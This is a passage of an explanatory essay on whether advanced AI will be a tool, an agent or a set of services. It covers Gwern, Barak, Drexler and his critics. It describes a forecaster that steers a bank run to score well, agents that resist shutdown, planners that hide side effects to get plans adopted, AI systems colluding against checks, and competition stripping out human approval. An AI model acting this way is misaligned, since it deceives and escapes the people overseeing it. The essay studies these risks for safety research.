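Armstrong acknowledged that his example was a toy case and that the real question was how far it generalised. Despite the word "want" in his title, the argument doesn't depend on a tool wanting anything. A company that asks a tool for the cheapest way to correct a thousand faults in its software could get the honest answer that the tool should correct them itself. The company can refuse, but it has little reason to if the advice is sound. The argument therefore gives quite strong reason to expect that good advice will often favour delegation, but less reason to expect that a tool will conceal what it is recommending.

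### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even an AI that recommends nothing can affect events by predicting them. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that makes itself true, and argue that automation worsens the problems with such predictions. Human forecasters also make self-fulfilling predictions. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, observes that if the US Federal Reserve predicts a recession, companies build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely. A company may build less even if its owner understands this effect, because the owner expects others to believe the forecast.

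Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through a case in which a newspaper's AI announces the probability *p* of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual chance of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The forecast matches the chance it produces at 10%, 60% and 90%, where one of the brackets is zero. Suppose that the AI earns a quadratic score, which is twice the probability it gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it gave to a run and to no run. When forecasts have no influence, this score rewards honesty. If the chance of a run were fixed at 10%, announcing 10% would earn 0.82 on average, while announcing 0% or 20% would earn 0.80. With the readers' reactions included, the results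 are different:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance that results | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the gain in score outweighs the penalty for the error. If the AI had announced 10%, the bank would probably have survived. Nobody gave the AI a preference about banks, and the scoring rule doesn't refer to them.

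Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from making it. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to make the mismatch arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is bounded. They show that no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about the same worry, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a company's forecasting system in the story is ostensibly set up to be as accurate as possible, but its forecasts move share prices and votes, and it nudges events towards whatever is easiest to predict.

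Whether a real predictor would do this depends on how its developers train it. The AI in the bank example compares forecasts by the scores they would earn after readers react. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system trained only on historical data may never learn to take its own influence into account. Developers could also try to remove the incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), for example, proposes a zero-sum competition between forecasters.

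Without that incentive, a forecast can still fulfil itself. Suppose the newspaper's AI announces the probability of a run, observes how the announcement changes the chance, and announces the new figure. If it starts at 50%, the chance falls to 47.6% and continues down towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the chance rises to 71.8% and continues up towards 90%. The AI isn't steering towards a run, but a high first guess makes one likely. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* adds that a predictor might not need a detailed model of itself to make such forecasts, if it believes that extremely good predictors exist. These accidents seem less dangerous than deliberate steering, because the AI isn't searching for the most predictable outcome, but depositors still lose their money in a run.

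### Which tools the argument reaches

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had described an agent and called it a tool. One suggested a more precise test, under which AIXI connected only to a monitor would still be an agent, because it would display whatever best served its goals without a user approving the choice. A program would be a tool if it calculated the best action and displayed it by a method not chosen for its effects.

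By that test, the tool in the disease example is an agent, and so is the bank forecaster. This defends Karnofsky's idea but makes it harder to apply. Both kinds of program put text on a screen and leave the rest to people, so to establish that a system is a tool, a developer has to both remove its ability to do anything else and know how it chooses the text.

Others objected that Yudkowsky had addressed only a small part of the range of possible tools, since Google Maps is a tool and does no original research. The objection is fair for route planners, but Karnofsky had told Tallinn that his program wasn't necessarily narrow, and Tallinn then proposed assuming it could outperform the best human teams at every intellectual task. Such a tool would have far more plans to choose from, and people would be less able to check them.

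Narrow tools can cause some of the same problems once enough people use them. One critic of Yudkowsky's reply imagined a program that gives schoolchildren career advice. It would do little harm if one child used it, but if every child used it and it recommended medicine to too many of them, the value of becoming a doctor would fall. The program would then have to choose which children to steer towards medicine, and the job prospects it forecast would depend partly on its own advice.

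The argument is most convincing for a general and very capable tool whose answers people can't check, especially if its developers trained it on how people respond to those answers. It doesn't show that such a tool would be as dangerous as an agent with the same abilities. People would still have to carry out each plan, which takes time and gives them chances to notice that something is wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that passing plans through a person might have some benefit, but wrote that he hadn't made much progress on saying precisely what it was.

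## The case that competition turns tools into agents

When a tool leaves each action to a person, that person can catch a bad plan, but waiting for them slows the work and costs money. A company that lets its AI act without waiting may beat one that doesn't. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, makes two arguments that this kind of pressure favors agents, either of which could be right if the other were wrong. The economic argument is that people will prefer agents even if tools are just as intelligent, because an agent gets things done while a tool only gives advice. The learning argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose what to look at, what to compute and what to try.

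### What a person in the loop costs

Gwern thinks people accept advice only until someone can sell them the result. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, ideally without driving. An investor wants profit, and advice to buy a stock is little use if the stock is worth buying for only a few microseconds. Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of Karnofsky's case for tools, made a similar prediction. One listed autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers as machines that people already trusted to act.

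Gwern's argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a process becomes when only part of it improves. Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and a person accounts for a share *h* of it. The machine's part takes 1 − *h*. If the machine becomes *k* times faster, its part takes (1 − *h*)/*k*, while the person takes as long as before. The speed-up is the old total time divided by the new one:

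*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If the person takes half the time and the machine becomes 10 times faster, *S* = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If *k* is unlimited, the machine's part takes no time and *S* = 1/0.5 = 2, so the process can never run more than twice as fast as it did at the start.

The formula also gives the gain from removing the person. For *h* = 0.5, and assuming the process still works without anyone's approval:

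| Machine's speed-up (*k*) | Whole process, with the person | Whole process, without the person | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 10 | 1.8 | 20 | 11 times |
| 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 101 times |

The incentive to drop the approval step therefore grows as the machine improves. Gwern expects companies to replace the person eventually, even if the AI is worse in many other respects.

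Gwern's clearest case is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half of a firm's delay, a rival without that person could keep trading first. Gwern connects this to Knight Capital, a firm whose faulty trading software caused huge losses in 2012. He argues that no high-frequency trading firm can keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so when something goes wrong, it is hard for anyone to understand the problem and step in before the losses mount.

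Trading is close to the best possible case for the argument, because speed matters so much and a person would have to approve a great many tiny decisions. Suppose instead that a program works on a task for eight hours and a person then takes one minute to approve the result. Approval takes about 0.2% of the total time. Making the program 10 times faster makes the whole process 9.8 times faster, and no speedup of the program could make it more than 481 times faster. A company using such a program has little reason to remove the approval step. It does have a reason to prefer a few large approvals to many small ones, but nobody can check much of eight hours' work in a minute.

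Gwern thinks approvals tend to decay in this way. He reports signs that operational pressure was turning the US military's drone operators into rubber stamps. By 2019, he writes, the Pentagon had begun in its papers to back away from the promise that a human would always decide, and to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

Amdahl's law measures how much the person slows the work, but not what the person contributes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents, but replaces *h* with the share of the work that is new. In that model the person does work the agents can't, so a company that removed the person couldn't finish the job. The paper also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, under which people can use the extra capacity to do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed amount sooner.

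### Human-computer chess teams

Chess is a good place to look for the point at which the person stops contributing, because people, programs and teams of both have all played it competitively. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two measures that are easy to confuse. Let *P*(H) be the person's performance alone, *P*(A) the AI's, and *P*(H + A) the team's. Then

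augmentation = *P*(H + A) − *P*(H)

synergy = *P*(H + A) − the larger of *P*(H) and *P*(A)

If a person scores 50 on some task, a program 90 and the two together 80, augmentation (the gain over the person alone) is 30 and synergy (the gain over the better of the two) is −10. A company deciding whether to keep the person should look at synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that augmentation was positive on average but synergy was not.

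In Gwern's history of human-computer chess teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used a program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were leaving most of the play to programs and choosing among their suggestions. From about 2007, he writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square, and people's work was mostly preparing openings.

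*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that human-computer teams beat the best programs playing alone in a set of tournaments between 2005 and 2008. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human usually decided which program to trust when two of them disagreed, until engines became too strong for this to make sense. A program can now do that job too. Researchers combined up to 10 decision-making systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

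Gwern's date of 2007 looks too early for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use any program. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a 2017 game that Edwards won with a new twelfth move, prepared before play started. Programs had underrated the move because it appears to lose a piece at a shallow search depth. Edwards later became world champion, but by then winning had become very hard. He won the final with two more wins than losses, one of his wins came from a clerical error, and strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

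So human help remained valuable for about a decade longer in games with plenty of time to think, and then it faded in those games too. This supports Gwern's prediction about the direction of change, but not any particular timetable. The chess example may also overstate how easily people will become useless in other fields. A chess program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won, which isn't possible in running a hospital. The only reason to keep a human on a chess team was to win, whereas a hospital also has reason to keep someone who can prevent a rare disaster.

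### Why agents might learn better

Gwern considers his second argument more important. He uses "action" very broadly, for any choice that affects what a system computes or learns, and finds such choices at several levels:

| Level | Example of a choice |
|---|---|
| Inside one computation | Which parts of a sentence to concentrate on when translating it |
| In training | Which examples to train on next, or how large an adjustment to make |
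| In collecting data | Which unlabelled photos to ask a person to label |
| In designing the system | How many layers a neural network should have |
| In the outside world | Which movement a robot arm should try next |

At the first level, a system may also choose how long to keep computing, or when to look something up in an external memory.

Such choices help because some information is far more useful than the rest. Suppose a program has to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need about 1,000 tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it will need 10, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites the general form of this result for a toy problem, in which the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows with log(1/ε) for a learner that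 picks its own examples and with 1/ε for a passive learner.

Passive data sometimes contain nothing useful. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a recording of random movements may not contain a single success for a system to learn from. An agent can repeat the movements that came closest and improve on them. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that programs trained only on human games can respond badly to lines of play so poor that no human in the data tried them.

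These are good reasons to train systems by reinforcement learning and let them manage their own computation, but weaker reasons to let the finished system act without approval. AlphaGo ran all its experiments on a simulated board, and after training it could have recommended moves to a human player without becoming any worse at Go. Most of the choices in the table affect nothing outside the computer, but the last row involves real experiments. A system that learns from them will learn more slowly if a person has to approve each one, and the Amdahl calculation applies again.

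YouTube is a more awkward case for defenders of tools. It replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that accounts for the later effects of each recommendation. Gwern quotes the project's lead author, who in a 2019 talk called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still decide what to click, but YouTube gained by choosing recommendations for their effect on viewers, the property that made Yudkowsky's disease-curing tool dangerous. Competition can therefore make a tool riskier even when humans still approve each action.

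### The "trivial proof"

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can behave as a tool by choosing to take no action except to communicate. Everything a tool can do is therefore also open to an agent, so the agent's best option must be at least as good as the tool's.

This is correct about the best behaviour in each set, but training doesn't always find it. Gwern states two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. An agent that manages a warehouse might have to try several bad layouts before it finds a good one. If the owner needs an answer this week, a tool that works from existing records could easily do better. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to implement and can take much more computation to train, though he expects them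 to eventually do better than tools.

"At least as good" includes "equally good", so Gwern allows that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equal in intelligence. He relies on the evidence about learning to show that agents usually do have an advantage.

Another problem is that the proof compares only performance. An employee who can spend the company's money can do everything an employee without that power can, and might do some of it better. Companies still restrict who can make payments, because they care about the worst case as well as the average one. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

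### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents but doubts that most of the agents' intelligence will come from acting. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compares a language model to a forklift, which has no aims of its own but would make Barak stronger than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk. He suggests that a model trained to predict text could lend intelligence to a person or an AI agent in the same way.

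Barak's technical reason is that prediction makes it easy to use a great deal of computation. A training program can check every prediction against existing text, but an agent has to act and then wait to find out how well it did. Barak argues that nobody could carry out trillions of training steps by the second method. He estimated that pretraining took 99.9% of the computation used to build a chatbot like GPT-3.5, and that all later adjustments amounted to a light adapter. He therefore sees tools and agents as specialising, with large static predictors doing most of the intellectual work and agents drawing on them.

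This is a good reply to the learning argument, at least for the models Barak was describing, which got most of their ability from text they had no part in choosing. Developers have since made more use of reinforcement learning, so the share of ability that comes from such text is probably lower now. Barak's point is a much weaker reply to the economic argument, and he doesn't offer it as one. A critic in the comments pointed out that a good text predictor is easy to turn into an agent and that competition gives people a reason to do it. Barak had already agreed that fine-tuning or a suitable prompt could turn a predictor into an agent.

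The share of computation also doesn't determine how dangerous the agent is. The last 0.1% of training could have a large effect on what an agent pursues, just as a forklift driver supplies almost none of the lifting power but decides where the load goes. If many agents can use the same predictor, Barak expects many agents with competing objectives rather than a single dominant one, though he adds that this might not be any safer.

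### How much autonomy competition requires

Some critics think Gwern moves too quickly from systems that make some choices to systems that act freely. A system can be allowed to pick training examples without being allowed to move money. Even trading programs, among the most autonomous systems in commercial use, work under tight limits. A company could get most of the benefit of speed by letting a system decide on its own within such limits and requiring human approval for everything else.

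Limiting an agent to approved actions should work well wherever someone can list those actions in advance. It is harder for a job like managing a department, where much of an agent's value would come from handling unforeseen situations. Competition would then push companies to loosen the limits, and they would not find out which limits had mattered until they had removed them.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky proposed responding to a race with security measures to stop reckless programmers from launching unsafe agents. But the competition Gwern describes also affects careful companies, which can remove approval steps one at a time, each after a long period without errors, as Karnofsky was willing to do for data collection. If agents arrive this way, there may be no single launch for a security service to prevent. Any restriction would then have to apply to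 what systems can do or are allowed to do, as Aguirre's proposed limits would.

### The planning overhang

If people do manage to hold back agents while tools keep improving, the first strong agent might be more dangerous. In *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, Larks (2024) describes an older expectation that early agents would plan poorly, have about as much influence as an ordinary, not very effective person, and improve gradually. Instead, developers produced language models that were good at planning and forecasting but didn't seem to pursue much of anything. A later agent could use these models immediately. Larks compares this to a "hardware overhang", in which a large stock of computing power already exists when someone invents the algorithm that can exploit it.

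Larks tentatively suggests that it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the available planners are still weak. The same reasoning makes some safety research look less useful, since improvements to tools would also help a future agent that uses them. One commenter on *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* objected that whoever develops a dangerous technology first can't expect everyone else to stop when they do. Another argued that existing models were harmless because they lacked agency, so governments should prohibit goal-maximising agents and let people use language models with scaffolding. The commenter thought this was feasible because society has managed to hold back cloning.

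Human cloning is an encouraging precedent but not a close one, because it has little commercial value, while agents would save money for almost any business. Someone commenting on Karnofsky's reposted argument raised a similar precedent, that nobody seemed to have built a cobalt bomb. Someone replied that a weapon able to destroy the world offers its builder nothing, while AI promises enormous benefits.

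Since Larks wrote in July 2024, developers have turned language models themselves into agents, so the planner and the agent now often improve together and the gap between them is smaller. The worry applies mainly to a policy that permits ever more capable tools but bans making them autonomous. The longer such a ban lasted, the larger the effect a single violation could have, because the tools would be more capable by then.

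### Whether the agents would have dangerous goals

Gwern's arguments are about whether people will build agents, but the risk argument also requires those agents to have goals that bring them into conflict with people. A trading program makes thousands of trades without approval in pursuit of profit, but it doesn't try to stop its owner from switching it off. Amdahl's law applies equally to an agent that would accept correction and one that would resist it. Gwern's case supports the second premise in Carlsmith's calculation, that there are strong incentives to build planning systems, which Carlsmith gave a probability of 80%. Changing only that figure, to 100%, raises the overall probability only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

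Competition might also affect agents' goals, but the direction isn't obvious. Customers won't knowingly pay for an agent that disobeys them, so companies have good reason to correct any misalignment that customers can see. Companies have less reason to look for misalignment that doesn't show up in ordinary use, especially if a rival is about to release its own product. Dropping human approvals also removes some of the people who might have noticed a problem.

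A product can even acquire a goal that nobody intended. Gwern suspects that this has already happened to Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests variations of it on users and keeps those that increase use. If so, the whole system of software, tests and drivers tends to increase traffic and advertising revenue, even though the route planner only scores routes. Gwern calls this system a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function. Its goal is mild, and Google's staff can change the tests whenever they like. They might not be able to if the system were an agent that planned to stop them.

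## The case that advanced AI need not be a single agent

AI systems could act without human approval of each step and still not be the kind of agent that the standard argument describes. Drexler, who worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts that many AI systems will act in the world, and he is willing to call a self-driving car, which plans and makes decisions, an agent. But he denies that more capable AI has to be a single entity with goals that outlast its tasks.

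In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. A service is a system that performs a task for a client, within limits on its results, resources and time. The services are comprehensive because together they could do anything people want done, including developing new services. Drexler (2018) said in a talk that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in this name as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence".

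### Limited tasks and separate systems

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and stops. It would translate better if it knew more history, psychology and chemistry. A superhuman translator might therefore know more about the world than any person, but it would use that knowledge only to choose words.

He thinks that stronger optimisation would make a service more focused. If developers reward speed as well as quality, any computation that doesn't help with translation slows the service, so training will tend to remove it. Well-optimised components, he writes, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is reasonable for things a system does constantly but weaker for things it does rarely. If an unwanted behaviour used a millionth of the system's computation, removing it would barely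 improve the score.

Even if each service is harmless, a group of them might behave like a single agent. Drexler's answer starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A single service can meet those conditions trivially, because a system that acts only once can't contradict itself. But a group of such services needn't have any utility function. Suppose three services rank three plans by different standards:

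| Standard | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | A | B | C |
| Cost | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

Suppose three AI services, each maximising its own utility function, choose among options A, B and C by majority vote. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the group is not maximising any utility function, although each member is. Drexler adds that services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and that a client can consult one without consulting the others.

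AI services don't have to form a single agent, but they could if, for example, one of them directed all the rest. Drexler accepts this possibility and writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He wants researchers to study when a combination of services would start to behave like an agent.

### AI research without a self-improving AI

Bostrom and others described an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. Drexler thinks the same acceleration could happen without such an AI. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing networks, choosing training settings, and testing the results, and a different system can do each one. By 2019, programs were finding better network designs than human experts had, although people still decided which kinds of design to search. Developers can use each improvement in the next generation of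 research tools, so progress speeds up, but each tool stays the same until developers replace it.

He thinks basic research could run quickly with little human guidance, because it produces algorithms and components that don't directly affect the world. People would guide the development of applications, where finding out what the client wants is part of the job anyway.

If this is right, doubts about self-improving agents are no reason to expect slow progress. People would also have superhuman services before anyone built a superhuman agent, and could use them to make that agent safe or to contain it. Drexler argues that such agents "offer no compelling value", but he also thinks so many people want to build one that somebody will unless others prevent it. His 2023 update, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, describes his proposal as "additive rather than subtractive", meaning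 that he assumes worries about agents are important.

### Whether separate services can compete

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

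Some tasks don't divide easily. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had built from conversations and reading and which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the reply. He didn't object to an AI with parts, but he thought that parts with roles people can understand would lose to parts that training had shaped freely.

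The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* on LessWrong. In computer vision and language processing, networks that learned a whole task had beaten systems that people had divided into stages. Shah therefore expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build one, although he expected services to arrive first.

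Drexler doubted that "the whole task" meant anything for a fully general system. In his 2018 talk he asked what single reward could teach a system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. Text prediction has since proved to be much of the answer, because training on it made language models competent at chemistry, Greek and much else. This counts against the idea that developers would train a separate system for each service. It counts less against his main claim, since a general model can have broad knowledge without lasting goals, and developers can run many copies of it in different roles. Drexler has suggested this himself in Alignment Forum comments about prompting a model to simulate "diverse, transient agents on the fly". But copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, which makes them less useful for checking each other.

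Someone or something also has to coordinate the services. Ngo argued that an overseer able to combine them for any task would need superhuman planning, broad knowledge of the world, and training on very long projects. If the overseer were goal-directed, it could use all the other services to pursue its goal. He guessed that Drexler would want to divide the overseer into smaller services too, which would return them to their disagreement about whether divided systems can compete.

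Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found Drexler's picture plausible. He noted that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. He was unsure whether thinking divides the same way. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, has few past cases to learn from and seems to need general common sense. Drexler agrees, but thinks a system could have common sense without being an agent. Alexander also wondered whether training in simulated worlds would produce agents more easily than services, and whether a very capable system would have to choose for itself what to look at and think about, as Gwern argues.

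Ngo and Drexler also disagreed about how long people would stay in charge. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company then has no reason to keep the executive and may hand control to a system instructed to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

In his report, though, Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. People will delegate trading and missile defence because these require fast reactions. Strategy usually allows time for thought, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. Leaders can take their time approving a plan that includes fast responses, as they do in American nuclear strategy. This answers the argument from speed well, but it is less reassuring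 about control, because an executive who can't tell which of five options is best adds little control by choosing one.

### What evolution selects and what training selects

Drexler returned to the subject in an essay of November 2025, which he revised in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. He suggests that people expect advanced AI to be a single agent because every intelligence they know is an animal or a person. They therefore expect an intelligent machine to pursue its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints. He calls this the creature frame. In his resource frame, AI is a pool of capabilities that people can combine and direct.

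An animal, however clever, passes on its abilities only if it survives long enough to reproduce, so all animal mental abilities developed in the service of survival and reproduction. Training, by contrast, adjusts an AI model's weights according to how well the model performs tasks, not whether it survives, and researchers choose network designs, training methods and data in much the same way.

| | Evolution | Machine learning |
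|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | Whole organisms | Weights, designs, training methods and data |
| Test | Surviving and reproducing | Performing tasks that people value |
| Contribution of failures | None, beyond the loss of their genes | Information that guides the next adjustment |
| Spread of improvements | Mostly within one line of descent | Between unrelated systems, through papers and shared code |
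| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |

Drexler concludes that AI systems by default have what he calls responsive agency. They apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a prompt or a role, and don't start projects of their own. He compares them to domestic animals such as dairy cattle, which produce far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to look after them. The comparison also illustrates his greatest worry, that AI will become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media feeds already do.

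Drexler doesn't think responsive agency is guaranteed. He distinguishes foundational drives, which organise everything else about a creature, as survival does for an animal, from contingent agency, which appears only under certain conditions. These include reinforcement learning in an environment, designs that maintain goals over time, and companies using AI to maximise profit. Contingent agency can also come from mimicry, because language models learn from text about people who want to stay alive, gain power and carry out long plans, and can reproduce this behaviour when the context calls for it. Drexler expects developers to be able to change such learned patterns through training and design, but thinks foundational drives would be much harder to counter.

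This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but it doesn't show that contingent agency is less dangerous while it lasts. The pi-calculating agent described earlier resisted its off switch without any survival instinct. Similarly, an agent that has learned from science fiction to refuse shutdown still refuses it. If it refuses only in certain contexts, developers may not notice, because their tests may not include those contexts.

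Training for task performance can also reward persistence indirectly. If a model's score depends on finishing a week-long job, interrupted attempts will score badly, and training may strengthen whatever behaviour avoids interruptions. Drexler allows that reinforcement learning can have such effects, but they make his claim about defaults depend on how developers train their systems. The claim could become less true as developers train for longer tasks.

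### A cancer programme in four parts

The essay proposes dividing large tasks into planning, decision, execution and assessment, as human organisations already do. Drexler calls this a Structured Agency Architecture. Cancer research makes a good test of it, because Nate Soares of MIRI had used curing cancer as an example of a goal too broad to give to an agent. An agent with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler's 2019 report replied that nobody would need to assign the research to one agent. In the terms of his later essay, a programme might work like this:

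1. **Planning.** Several models draft research programmes, perhaps one for earlier detection and another for drugs against a particular tumour. Each draft lists costs, benefits and risks to patients, and other models look for flaws in it. No system is committed to carrying out any of the drafts.
2. **Decision.** Funders, regulators and health officials choose a draft or send it back for revision. A model that predicts what people would object to helps them decide which parts to read most carefully.
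3. **Execution.** Separate systems design molecules, run laboratory experiments and analyse scans, each with its own budget, deadline and list of permitted actions. Doctors run the trials with patients who have agreed to take part.
4. **Assessment.** Other systems compare the results with the plan's predictions and watch for side effects. If a drug damages patients' livers, officials can stop the trial while the planners revise the programme.

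No single component has the goal of curing cancer, and nobody has to write a formal definition of human welfare. Kidnapping patients would not help the laboratory system with its task, which is to run the next experiment. Drexler would limit each component's authority and resources but not its intelligence, and he thinks the arrangement would work even if every component were superhuman.

The plan could still be dangerous. In the comments on Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why a planning service couldn't answer a request for a cancer cure with a plan that involved killing everyone and deceiving anyone who might stop it. Dai granted that a person could read and reject the plan, but was imagining someone in a hurry who had removed that step. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan, not to the service that wrote it. He thought this would make them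 easier to find and correct, though he admitted that he couldn't really say why.

Drexler has a more exact answer to the worry that a planner would mislead the people who choose whether to adopt its plans. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if adopted, and an honest description gives it a 50% chance of adoption. If developers score the planner on the results it brings about, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it hides a side effect and raises the chance of adoption to 90%, its expected score rises to 9. Drexler would instead score the plan on what would happen if people adopted it. That score is 10 however likely they are to adopt it, so the planner gains nothing by hiding the side effect.

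This removes one incentive to deceive, and would have helped with the tool that gave Yudkowsky's patient a false prognosis. It depends on developers who can estimate the value of 10 correctly and who want honest advice. Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose advice is merely appealing.

### Where the intelligence would be

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, didn't think that dividing the work would avoid the problem. He argued that either the separate systems would fail to capture "the heart of intelligence", and so wouldn't matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it. In the cancer programme, that system would most likely be the planner. Finding a new cure may take years of original research, during which the planner has to decide which questions to pursue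 and when to give up on an idea.

Drexler replied that he had never assumed the systems' intelligence would be limited. He argued that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that developers could easily arrange. Defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and developers could make AI systems more different from each other than people are. He also thought Soares was treating intelligence as a thing, like a mind, when it is a property, like the ability to solve problems. On that view, a system could have a great deal of intelligence without having aims of its own.

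The reply about collusion works only if a dangerous planner needs help from the models that check its plans. The planner may be able to deceive them on its own, since a research programme that would affect millions of people over decades is hard to check. Drexler's division gives people several chances to catch a bad planner, but Soares objects that they would still need to know how to build a good one.

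### A safe design and the choice to use it

Drexler thinks critics often turn his conditional claims into unconditional ones, so *The Resource Frame* lists what he is not claiming. He accepts that AI systems "can and do" exhibit goal-directed behavior and that arguments from instrumental convergence are "correct given their conditions". He also accepts that AI development poses serious risks, but thinks they are "differently located". Nor does he think capable systems are "automatically safe", since safety "requires deliberate design".

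He then argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof. They must show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in every sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that some designs and paths of development keep capable systems limited and steerable. This is logically correct, because one counterexample refutes a claim about all systems. It is a good reply to Omohundro, who attributed drives to advanced AI of any design.

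But the argument for risk doesn't have to cover every advanced system. Carlsmith's version needs only a substantial chance that people will build dangerous agents, even if they also build many safe systems. The argument for safety may be the one that has to cover every system, because a single dangerous one might cause a catastrophe if nobody can contain it. Every developer would then have to choose a safe design. If each of 20 developers had an independent 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

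The existence claim also needs more support than Drexler gives it. Human organisations show that large projects can be divided safely when the people doing each part are about as intelligent as the people in charge, but they don't show that this works when the planners are far more intelligent than the people choosing between their plans.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by an admirer, suggests that Drexler is describing what AI systems people could build, so that they can choose better. He is not quite predicting how people will build AI, or telling them how to. The guide lists some questions that he says little about, including when people would still want agents if they had other kinds of powerful systems. Alexander thought there would eventually be pressure to build agents because they would be more effective, as Gwern also argues. In *What is it to solve the alignment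 problem*, Carlsmith observes that people who avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents must either prevent such agents forever or learn to handle them.

Drexler's answer is to use limited systems for engineering, strategic planning and mock attacks, to build strong defences before any dangerous agent appears. If this worked, one careless developer out of 20 would not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

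Dai asked how there would be time for these preparations, since somebody could assemble an agent from services as soon as the services existed. Drexler's report suggests that a dangerous agent would require conceptual breakthroughs that services don't. Developers have since used ordinary scaffolding to turn language models into agents, which suggests that the delay between services and agents could be short, although these agents are much less capable than the ones Drexler had in mind.

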